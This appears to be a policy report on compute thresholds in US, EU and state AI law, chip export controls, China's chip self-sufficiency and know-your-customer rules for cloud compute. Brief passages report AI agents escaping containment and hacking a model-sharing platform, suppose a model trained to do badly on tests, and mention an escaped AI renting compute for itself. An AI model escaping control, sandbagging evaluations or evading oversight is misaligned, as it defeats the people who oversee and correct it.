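In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute. A year later he signed a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards good answers.

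Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

A developer far above the compute threshold may still not have to report a safety incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, by which they probably meant the threshold for harm. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or very large damage, or a model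 that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote both this law and an earlier bill, said the governor should have signed the earlier bill.

The legislature also made the threshold hard to change. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's sponsors removed a provision from the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year but can only recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold itself.

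New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed that June also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Such a model can gain much of the larger one's ability even though its training uses far fewer than 10^26 operations.

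Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires an outside audit. The Illinois disclosure and whistleblower requirements take effect in January 2027, and large developers' safety framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since the leading developers do business in all of them.

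Members of Congress have proposed heavier duties for developers of models above a compute threshold. In 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King suggested requiring a licence before release. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would send models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing programme. Congress has passed neither proposal. Rules with the same threshold can require a short report or an annual audit, or let regulators refuse release, so a rule's strictness depends as much on the duty as on the threshold.

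### Does more compute make a model more capable?

The case for compute thresholds holds only if models trained with more compute are more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, and developers know before a training run how much compute it will use.

The evidence for the first claim comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As compute, data and model size grow together, a model's average error in predicting text (its "loss") falls along a smooth curve. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish loss from capability, which means success at real tasks. Capability also tends to rise with compute, but less predictably. For instance, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until accuracy jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

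Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the tests. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't. If abilities do appear suddenly, officials have reason to examine any unusually large model closely, since nobody can be sure in advance what it will be able to do. But that uncertainty also means that no particular amount of compute marks the start of danger.

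Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size will do. Many smaller models now outperform much larger ones.

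A rule of thumb for language models helps to show how far apart two such models can be:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, does better on many standard tests than Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, though it was trained with less than a fifth of the compute. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations.

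Developers can also improve a model cheaply after its main training run, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that gained fivefold would perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^25, yet it would stay below the EU's threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold lower as a safety margin. Training thresholds also don't count the compute used to answer queries, which users can increase by letting the model reason at length or by running it many times and picking the best result.

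In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adds that many thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owe much of their skill to large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. The EU and California now count reinforcement learning, which answers part of this objection. However, a developer can still produce a leading model whose total compute falls below the threshold.

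Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed below 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that in many cases they used considerably less, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. An Anthropic employee has since clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

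"Most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26 operations, which would make the company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the California law requires reports only on "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would need no transparency report in California, and Anthropic would not have to report incidents involving it, though the law encourages voluntary reporting. The EU's rules would cover the model. On this evidence, the EU's lower threshold, which some critics considered too strict, covers the leading models better.

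Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but his figures suggest that it distinguishes between models well only when they were built in the same period with similar methods. The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from 2023, when no known model had reached it, and lawmakers in three states have since copied it.

### What happens to a fixed threshold over time

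Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combine many tests into one scale of capability, which lets them compare models that weren't run on the same tests.

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations today to train a model with some worrying ability. At six times the efficiency each year, another developer would need 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, two years later. That is 36 times less than California's threshold and well below the EU's. The result depends on the estimate:

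| Gain in efficiency | Operations needed two years later | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every nine months | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Fourfold a year | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |

The slowest rate comes from older research that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The middle rate is a cautious reading of Ball's figure of about 400 per cent a year. At the sixfold rate, a model like the one in the example would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months.

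The cost falls just as fast. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 93 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 30 per cent of their nominal speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $185 million. The later run would cost around $5 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university could afford.

These figures may exaggerate how easily small developers can catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. A technique that quadruples efficiency at 10^25 operations might do almost nothing at 10^20. An estimate based on the largest runs could overstate the saving for a smaller one, in which case the second developer in the example would need more than 2.8 × 10^24 operations. But that is still a large run, so the correction may be modest.

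Better efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but there is also a good reason to raise it: as chips get cheaper and companies spend more, more models exceed any fixed number. In 2017 only two models had taken more than 10^23 operations to train, and by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote there were over 200. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. These forecasts rely on public estimates of training compute, so the real numbers will be smaller if those estimates are often too high, as Kaplan reports for Claude.

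A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch the newest and least understood models has to rise with the largest models. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker likewise recommends thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

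Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which is adjusted for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a training run of 10^25 operations in 2025 would count as 3.6 × 10^26 in 2023 terms. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate this, since the result depends on the choice of performance test.

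Defenders of a focus on the frontier argue that it buys time. When only a few companies can build a model with a new ability, governments and developers can study it and prepare defences before the ability spreads. This argument is persuasive for software flaws, which companies can patch once they know about them. It is weaker where no good defence exists, because models that reach the same ability with less compute two years later would face no scrutiny under the same rule.

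### Does capability mean danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, accept that compute is a practical bottleneck for building the most advanced language models, but they object to treating it as a measure of how dangerous a system is. Ukraine's army uses small models, with millions of parameters rather than billions, on cheap chips about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset, is meant for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Both kinds of system have obvious military uses but fall far below any compute threshold.

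Defenders of compute thresholds themselves cite more examples, from biology and chemistry, of dangerous models that use little compute. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. It needed only a tiny amount of compute by the standards of large language models.

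Pistillo and colleagues answer that thresholds are for large general-purpose models, whose abilities are broad and hard to foresee, and that other rules should deal with specialised ones. The American order tried to do this with a lower threshold for biological models. The researchers admit that officials would find it hard to check how much of a model's training data was biological, and that a useful threshold might have to be so low that it would no longer restrict anything in practice.

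A high-compute model may also be fairly harmless in use if its developer has good safeguards. Chinese grading methods give more weight to where a system is used and by how many people. These factors predict some harms better than compute does, but they are of no use before release.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that officials could easily renegotiate the compute threshold because they never defined the harm it was meant to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that used 10^26 operations to define controlled models. Four months later the department announced it would withdraw the rule, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy rather than new evidence about misuse.

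Much of their evidence concerns chips and exports, where a threshold decides who may buy. Reporting and testing duties cost companies less, so there is less to bargain over. The record of reporting and testing thresholds is mixed. Executive Order 14110 lasted fifteen months, whereas the EU's threshold has stood since 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since legislated. But California's sponsors narrowed their bill to address opponents' concerns and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

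### Can developers know the number in advance?

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance. They have to choose the model's size and the amount of training data before they book the chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold, and Meta could have calculated this before training. The AI Act relies on this kind of planning, since companies are expected to know beforehand whether they will exceed the threshold.

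Tests of dangerous capabilities can't replace compute thresholds, because they can't be run until there is a model to test. They are also expensive, have no agreed standard and can miss abilities that appear only with better prompting or tools. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want to use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens next.

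Reinforcement learning makes the advance estimate less certain, because a developer can stop or extend the training depending on results. Ball notes that companies now update their models almost every week. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 operations before release, and each later update adds 10^25. Under California's counting rule, the model becomes a frontier model with the third update, months after users first got access. The developer must publish a transparency report if that update is a substantially modified version, but nobody would have examined the original release.

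No industry standard yet exists for measuring or reporting compute. Pistillo and colleagues mention that companies might find "creative ways" to count, or split work between suppliers. They think regulators could check the numbers afterwards, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. A company that trains on its own machines has no such outside record. Kaplan's remark that public estimates were too high suggests that outsiders can't reliably work out the figure from published information. In practice, the thresholds depend on what developers report.

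### Thresholds on companies and on loss

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. A rule for frontier developers could cover all their models, including those they use only internally, along with their security and research practices, and it would not need updating for each new training method. SB 53 already goes part of the way, since its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue. But a company that never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations falls outside the law, however capable its models and however large its revenue.

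In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, among other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as compute, so the limit would still apply to a laboratory that reached the same loss with a thirty-sixth of the operations.

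Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubts that a limit can be based on loss. Loss does not measure reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming. Developers could game it, and a cap on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. A compute limit can at least cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, if the rule is written to include both.

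## Export controls and China's drive for chips it controls

Unlike compute thresholds, which bind the developer of a training run, export controls bind the seller of chips, often before anyone has decided what to train on them. A company needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China an AI chip that counts as fast under a set formula.

### How the rules measure a chip

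The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits (NVIDIA, 2020 datasheet). Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 per cent above the threshold.

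At 8 bits the A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992, so a seller cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at another precision. The formula in China's 2023 Action Plan does not correct for precision in this way. BIS does not count the extra speed a chip gains by skipping multiplications by zero, which the British government includes in its "AI exaFLOPs".

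A seller might try to avoid the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones. BIS therefore also calculates a chip's "performance density", which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A density of 5.92 or more lowers the TPP limit to 1,600. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. If Nvidia split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 at the same density and would still need a licence.

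TPP also measures whole shipments. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants must state the total TPP of each item they want to export. For 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the total is about 15.8 million. Officials can add up and ration compute in TPP, as they might with steel in tonnes.

### From the first rule to the defence bill

The first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that were fast at arithmetic and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed, and sold them in China for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed criterion, added the density test and covered more countries. It also required licences for sales to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or a parent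 company in China.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which combines slow arithmetic with fast memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for a looser set of limits.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In January 2025 it told contract manufacturers such as TSMC to presume that any advanced processor they make needs a licence, unless an approved designer vouches for its performance or the processor has fewer transistors than a set threshold. A few months earlier, parts made by TSMC had been found in Huawei's AI chips.

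The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 limited exports of both chips and models worldwide. It exempted 18 close partners from most limits and capped most other countries at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each until 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to comply.

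The administration reversed itself on the H20 as well. In April 2025 it required a licence, citing the speed of the chip's memory and links. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200's TPP as 15,832.

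The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made this a rule in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory is below a set speed. The new TPP limit is more than four times the original 4,800. The next section discusses another rule, from November 2026, which covers data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies.

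Congress may tighten the policy again. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act concerns tracking exported chips, a dispute covered in a later section. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

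### What allies control

American rules also bind foreign companies. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made in Taiwan needs an American licence if its maker used certain American software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does.

The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls, mainly on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for some older ones. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Neither country's rules name China. Taiwan put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them.

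The MATCH Act would give such partners 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to Faisal. After negotiations, its sponsors replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

### What the controls are for

BIS justified the 2023 rule on military grounds, saying it wanted to limit China's development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve all of them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a broader contest and treats the controls as mainly about the race for advanced AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

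Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different argument for the H200 decision, saying controlled sales of the chip would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers.

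A policy that succeeds on one of these aims can fail on another. An army can run small targeting models on cheap chips, so the controls may hardly affect some weapons even if they leave China far behind in total compute. Selling H200s may keep customers loyal to Nvidia while helping China catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would provide more AI compute than China could produce domestically until at least 2028. At 16-bit precision, they would provide about 2,970 EFLOPS, more than the 2,592 China reported nationwide in September.

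### Evidence on the effects

#### Chinese data centres and chips

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate its capacity. They worked out from the cooling equipment how much power the servers could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times that capacity.

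The central estimate is about 80 EFLOPS at 16 bits, below the 100 EFLOPS at which Executive Order 14110 required American owners to report a cluster. It is only about 3 per cent of China's reported total. By Epoch AI's national estimates, the United States leads China by about seven to one, so the gap between the largest sites is roughly twice as wide as the gap between the countries. The gap between sites matters most for very large training runs. Inner Mongolia has plenty of electricity, which suggests that chips are the scarcer input.

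Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. The full Epoch AI report puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. China's reported computing capacity grew by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei's output over nine months would come to roughly 650 EFLOPS, so other Chinese designers, foreign chips or changes in how capacity is counted must explain the rest.

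The effect of the controls is hard to separate from the lead that Nvidia and TSMC already had. The clearest evidence that the controls matter is in memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of this year's Ascend chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, 750,000 use slower memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

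Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is also slower than the previous one, the 910C, with a TPP of about 8,000 against roughly 12,000 by Epoch AI's figures. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably made the 950 smaller to suit SMIC's less mature process. If so, the lower performance is a direct effect of cutting Huawei off from TSMC.

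Chinese developers also describe a chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

#### What the controls have not prevented

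The case against the controls is stronger for models than for chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, even though American companies owned far more chips. It argues that the American advantage in total compute would matter more for spreading AI through the economy than for any single model. If so, the controls may limit how many people China's AI can serve while doing less to hold back its best models.

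Smuggling and stockpiling also weaken the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers with his company's chips are reaching China illegally, according to Faisal. BIS skipped a long notice period in 2022 partly to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling. Huawei built up a large stock of Korean memory when it saw a rule coming.

Critics also say the controls help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz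 China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

These examples show that Chinese chips are usable, but they are weaker evidence that there are enough of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for several more years because Chinese chip software is unstable and poorly documented, though they can train on domestic chips at a higher cost. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, when it set up a national investment fund, so the controls sped up an existing policy.

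There is good evidence that the controls have reduced China's supply of advanced chips, but weaker evidence that they have kept its models far behind. None of it measures the controls' effect on Chinese weapons, which was BIS's first stated concern.

### "Independently controllable" compute

The Chinese policy phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), is older than the chip controls. Article 24 of China's 2015 National Security Law commits the state to developing independently controllable technology in strategic fields.

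The 2023 Action Plan for compute extended China's drive for chips it controls to data centres. The plan calls for more research on processors, GPUs and servers, and for faster use of the results, but it sets no quota for Chinese chips. The 2023 rules on generative AI encourage "secure and trustworthy" chips but do not require anyone to buy them.

Cities have set more exact goals. Shanghai wanted more than half of the chips in new AI computing centres to be Chinese by 2025. Under its municipal plan, Beijing aims to be able to build fully "independently controllable" centres by 2027. A city that collects data as Xiamen does can easily check the share of Chinese chips.

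The strictest measure is unpublished guidance that Reuters reported in November 2025. Regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. The guidance covered even the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. In May 2023, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) had already barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory-chip maker Micron.

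Chips that count as Chinese by brand can still depend on foreign suppliers. A teardown described by Epoch AI found processors from TSMC and memory from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's 910C. A centre full of these chips would meet a quota for Chinese chips, although Huawei could not have made them in that form without foreign suppliers. The Ascend 950 depends much less on foreign suppliers but is slower than the 910C.

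Planners therefore have to trade off independence against capacity. While a state-funded centre waits for Ascend chips, it adds nothing towards the 9,800 EFLOPS target for 2030. This is one reason officials put so much effort into scheduling the chips they already have.

### China's controls on materials

China also restricts exports. In August 2023 its Ministry of Commerce began to require licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips, lasers and solar cells. China produces almost all the world's primary gallium. In December 2024, a day after the American rule on HBM, the ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

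The broadest Chinese rule came in October 2025 and covered rare earths, metals that chipmaking machines need in small amounts. Like the American foreign direct product rule, it would have applied to products made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export such a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value. Officials were to judge applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. BIS uses a similar threshold for advanced logic chips, 16 or 14 nanometres.

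In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, the ministry suspended this rule for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones.

### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the American rules

Chinese officials mostly criticise the American controls as an abuse of trade rules. China brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, and the Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and disrupting supply chains. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle national security questions. Beijing repeated its complaint about supply chains in July 2026, when members of Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat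 to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

In China, officials and commentators often speak of 卡脖子, "gripping by the neck", meaning a foreign hold on something China cannot yet make. In this framing, dependence is a weakness that China must remove whether or not the American rules are lawful. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded calmer when he told People's Daily in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones but that linking many of them could make up the difference.

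Some scholars have been more open about the costs. In January 2022, before the first chip rule, Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies concluded in a report that technological separation would hurt both the United States and China, and probably China more. The report disappeared from the institute's website within days.

### The same chips under both sets of rules

The American and Chinese governments both raised concerns about the H20 in 2025. In April American officials worried that its memory would help China too much. On 31 July, soon after they had agreed to license it again, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors" through which someone could track it or shut it down, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that it did.

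The table compares how the two governments treat five chips. The figures for Blackwell and the 910C are rounded conversions from Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.

| Chip | TPP | American rule on sales to China, early December 2026 | Chinese state-funded data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Licence, case by case | Excluded |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Licence, because of its memory and links | Excluded |
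| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Licence, case by case | Excluded |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | about 40,000 | Licence, normally refused | Excluded |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | None, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using it may break American rules | Allowed |

The American rules vary with a chip's speed, while the Chinese guidance varies only with the nationality of its maker. BIS limits which chips leave the United States, and its rules bind sellers, including foreign ones. The Chinese guidance limits which chips enter China and binds buyers, though so far mainly those using public money.

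Both governments justify these measures on national security grounds. American officials fear how China could use the chips, while Chinese officials fear that the United States could withhold or tamper with them. Licensing more H200s would ease China's shortage but leave it just as dependent on the United States, which changed its rules on the H20 twice in four months. Making more Ascend chips would reduce that dependence but, from the American point of view, defeat the purpose of the controls.

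## Know-your-customer rules and rented compute

An export licence applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, but a company can rent the same chip over the internet without moving or buying it. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals abroad provide more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies.

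### The Egan and Heim scheme

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, so that criminals can't move money anonymously. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for American companies that rent out compute. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first around the amount used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. It reviews the number regularly.
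2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it records anyway for billing, and converts them into operations. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold show which customers are getting close.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. It checks the answers against official registers and asks what the compute is for.
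4. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. These could include companies with strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
5. The provider cuts off customers who have not completed the checks. It also refuses above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, unless they have a licence.

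Suppose the threshold were 10^25 operations. An H100 performs at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at 16-bit precision, so a customer would reach the threshold after 2.8 million chip-hours, or 116 days with 1,000 chips. The warnings would come on days 58 and 93. The provider would overestimate the compute used for the final training run, because chips rarely reach their nominal speed and developers also run many experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what the final training run needs. This error is fairly harmless in a filter, since it only makes the checks happen earlier.

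Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting compute to China. A provider can switch off a rented chip at any time and see how much compute the customer uses, while a government can't recall a chip after export. They also feared that a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push Chinese developers toward domestic chips or other suppliers. In a footnote, they add that requiring every large customer to be a verified legal entity would also make it harder for an AI system that escaped control to rent machines for itself.

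### What the US government did

The first American rule on identifying cloud customers was a response to hackers who had been renting American servers to disguise their location. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for a further rule requiring them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule combining the two in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address,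 means of payment and internet addresses. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports but left his 2021 order in place.

The Remote Access Security Act would change export law to let BIS control remote use of a restricted chip as it controls shipment. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill had not advanced further by mid-November, and it is not among the three export-control bills in the House's final defence bill.

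BIS has introduced customer checks through chip licences. Under its January 2026 rule on the H200, exporters get a case-by-case review only if they can show they have know-your-customer procedures and safeguards against remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

#### The November 2026 rule

The broadest measure has been in force since 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Officials decide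 applications case by case.

BIS licenses chips according to their use, so its authority over the hardware now extends to renting out the chips, although it has not declared that renting is an export. This seems to leave a gap inside the United States, because a chip sold to a data centre in Virginia is never exported. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have covered a Chinese company renting there.

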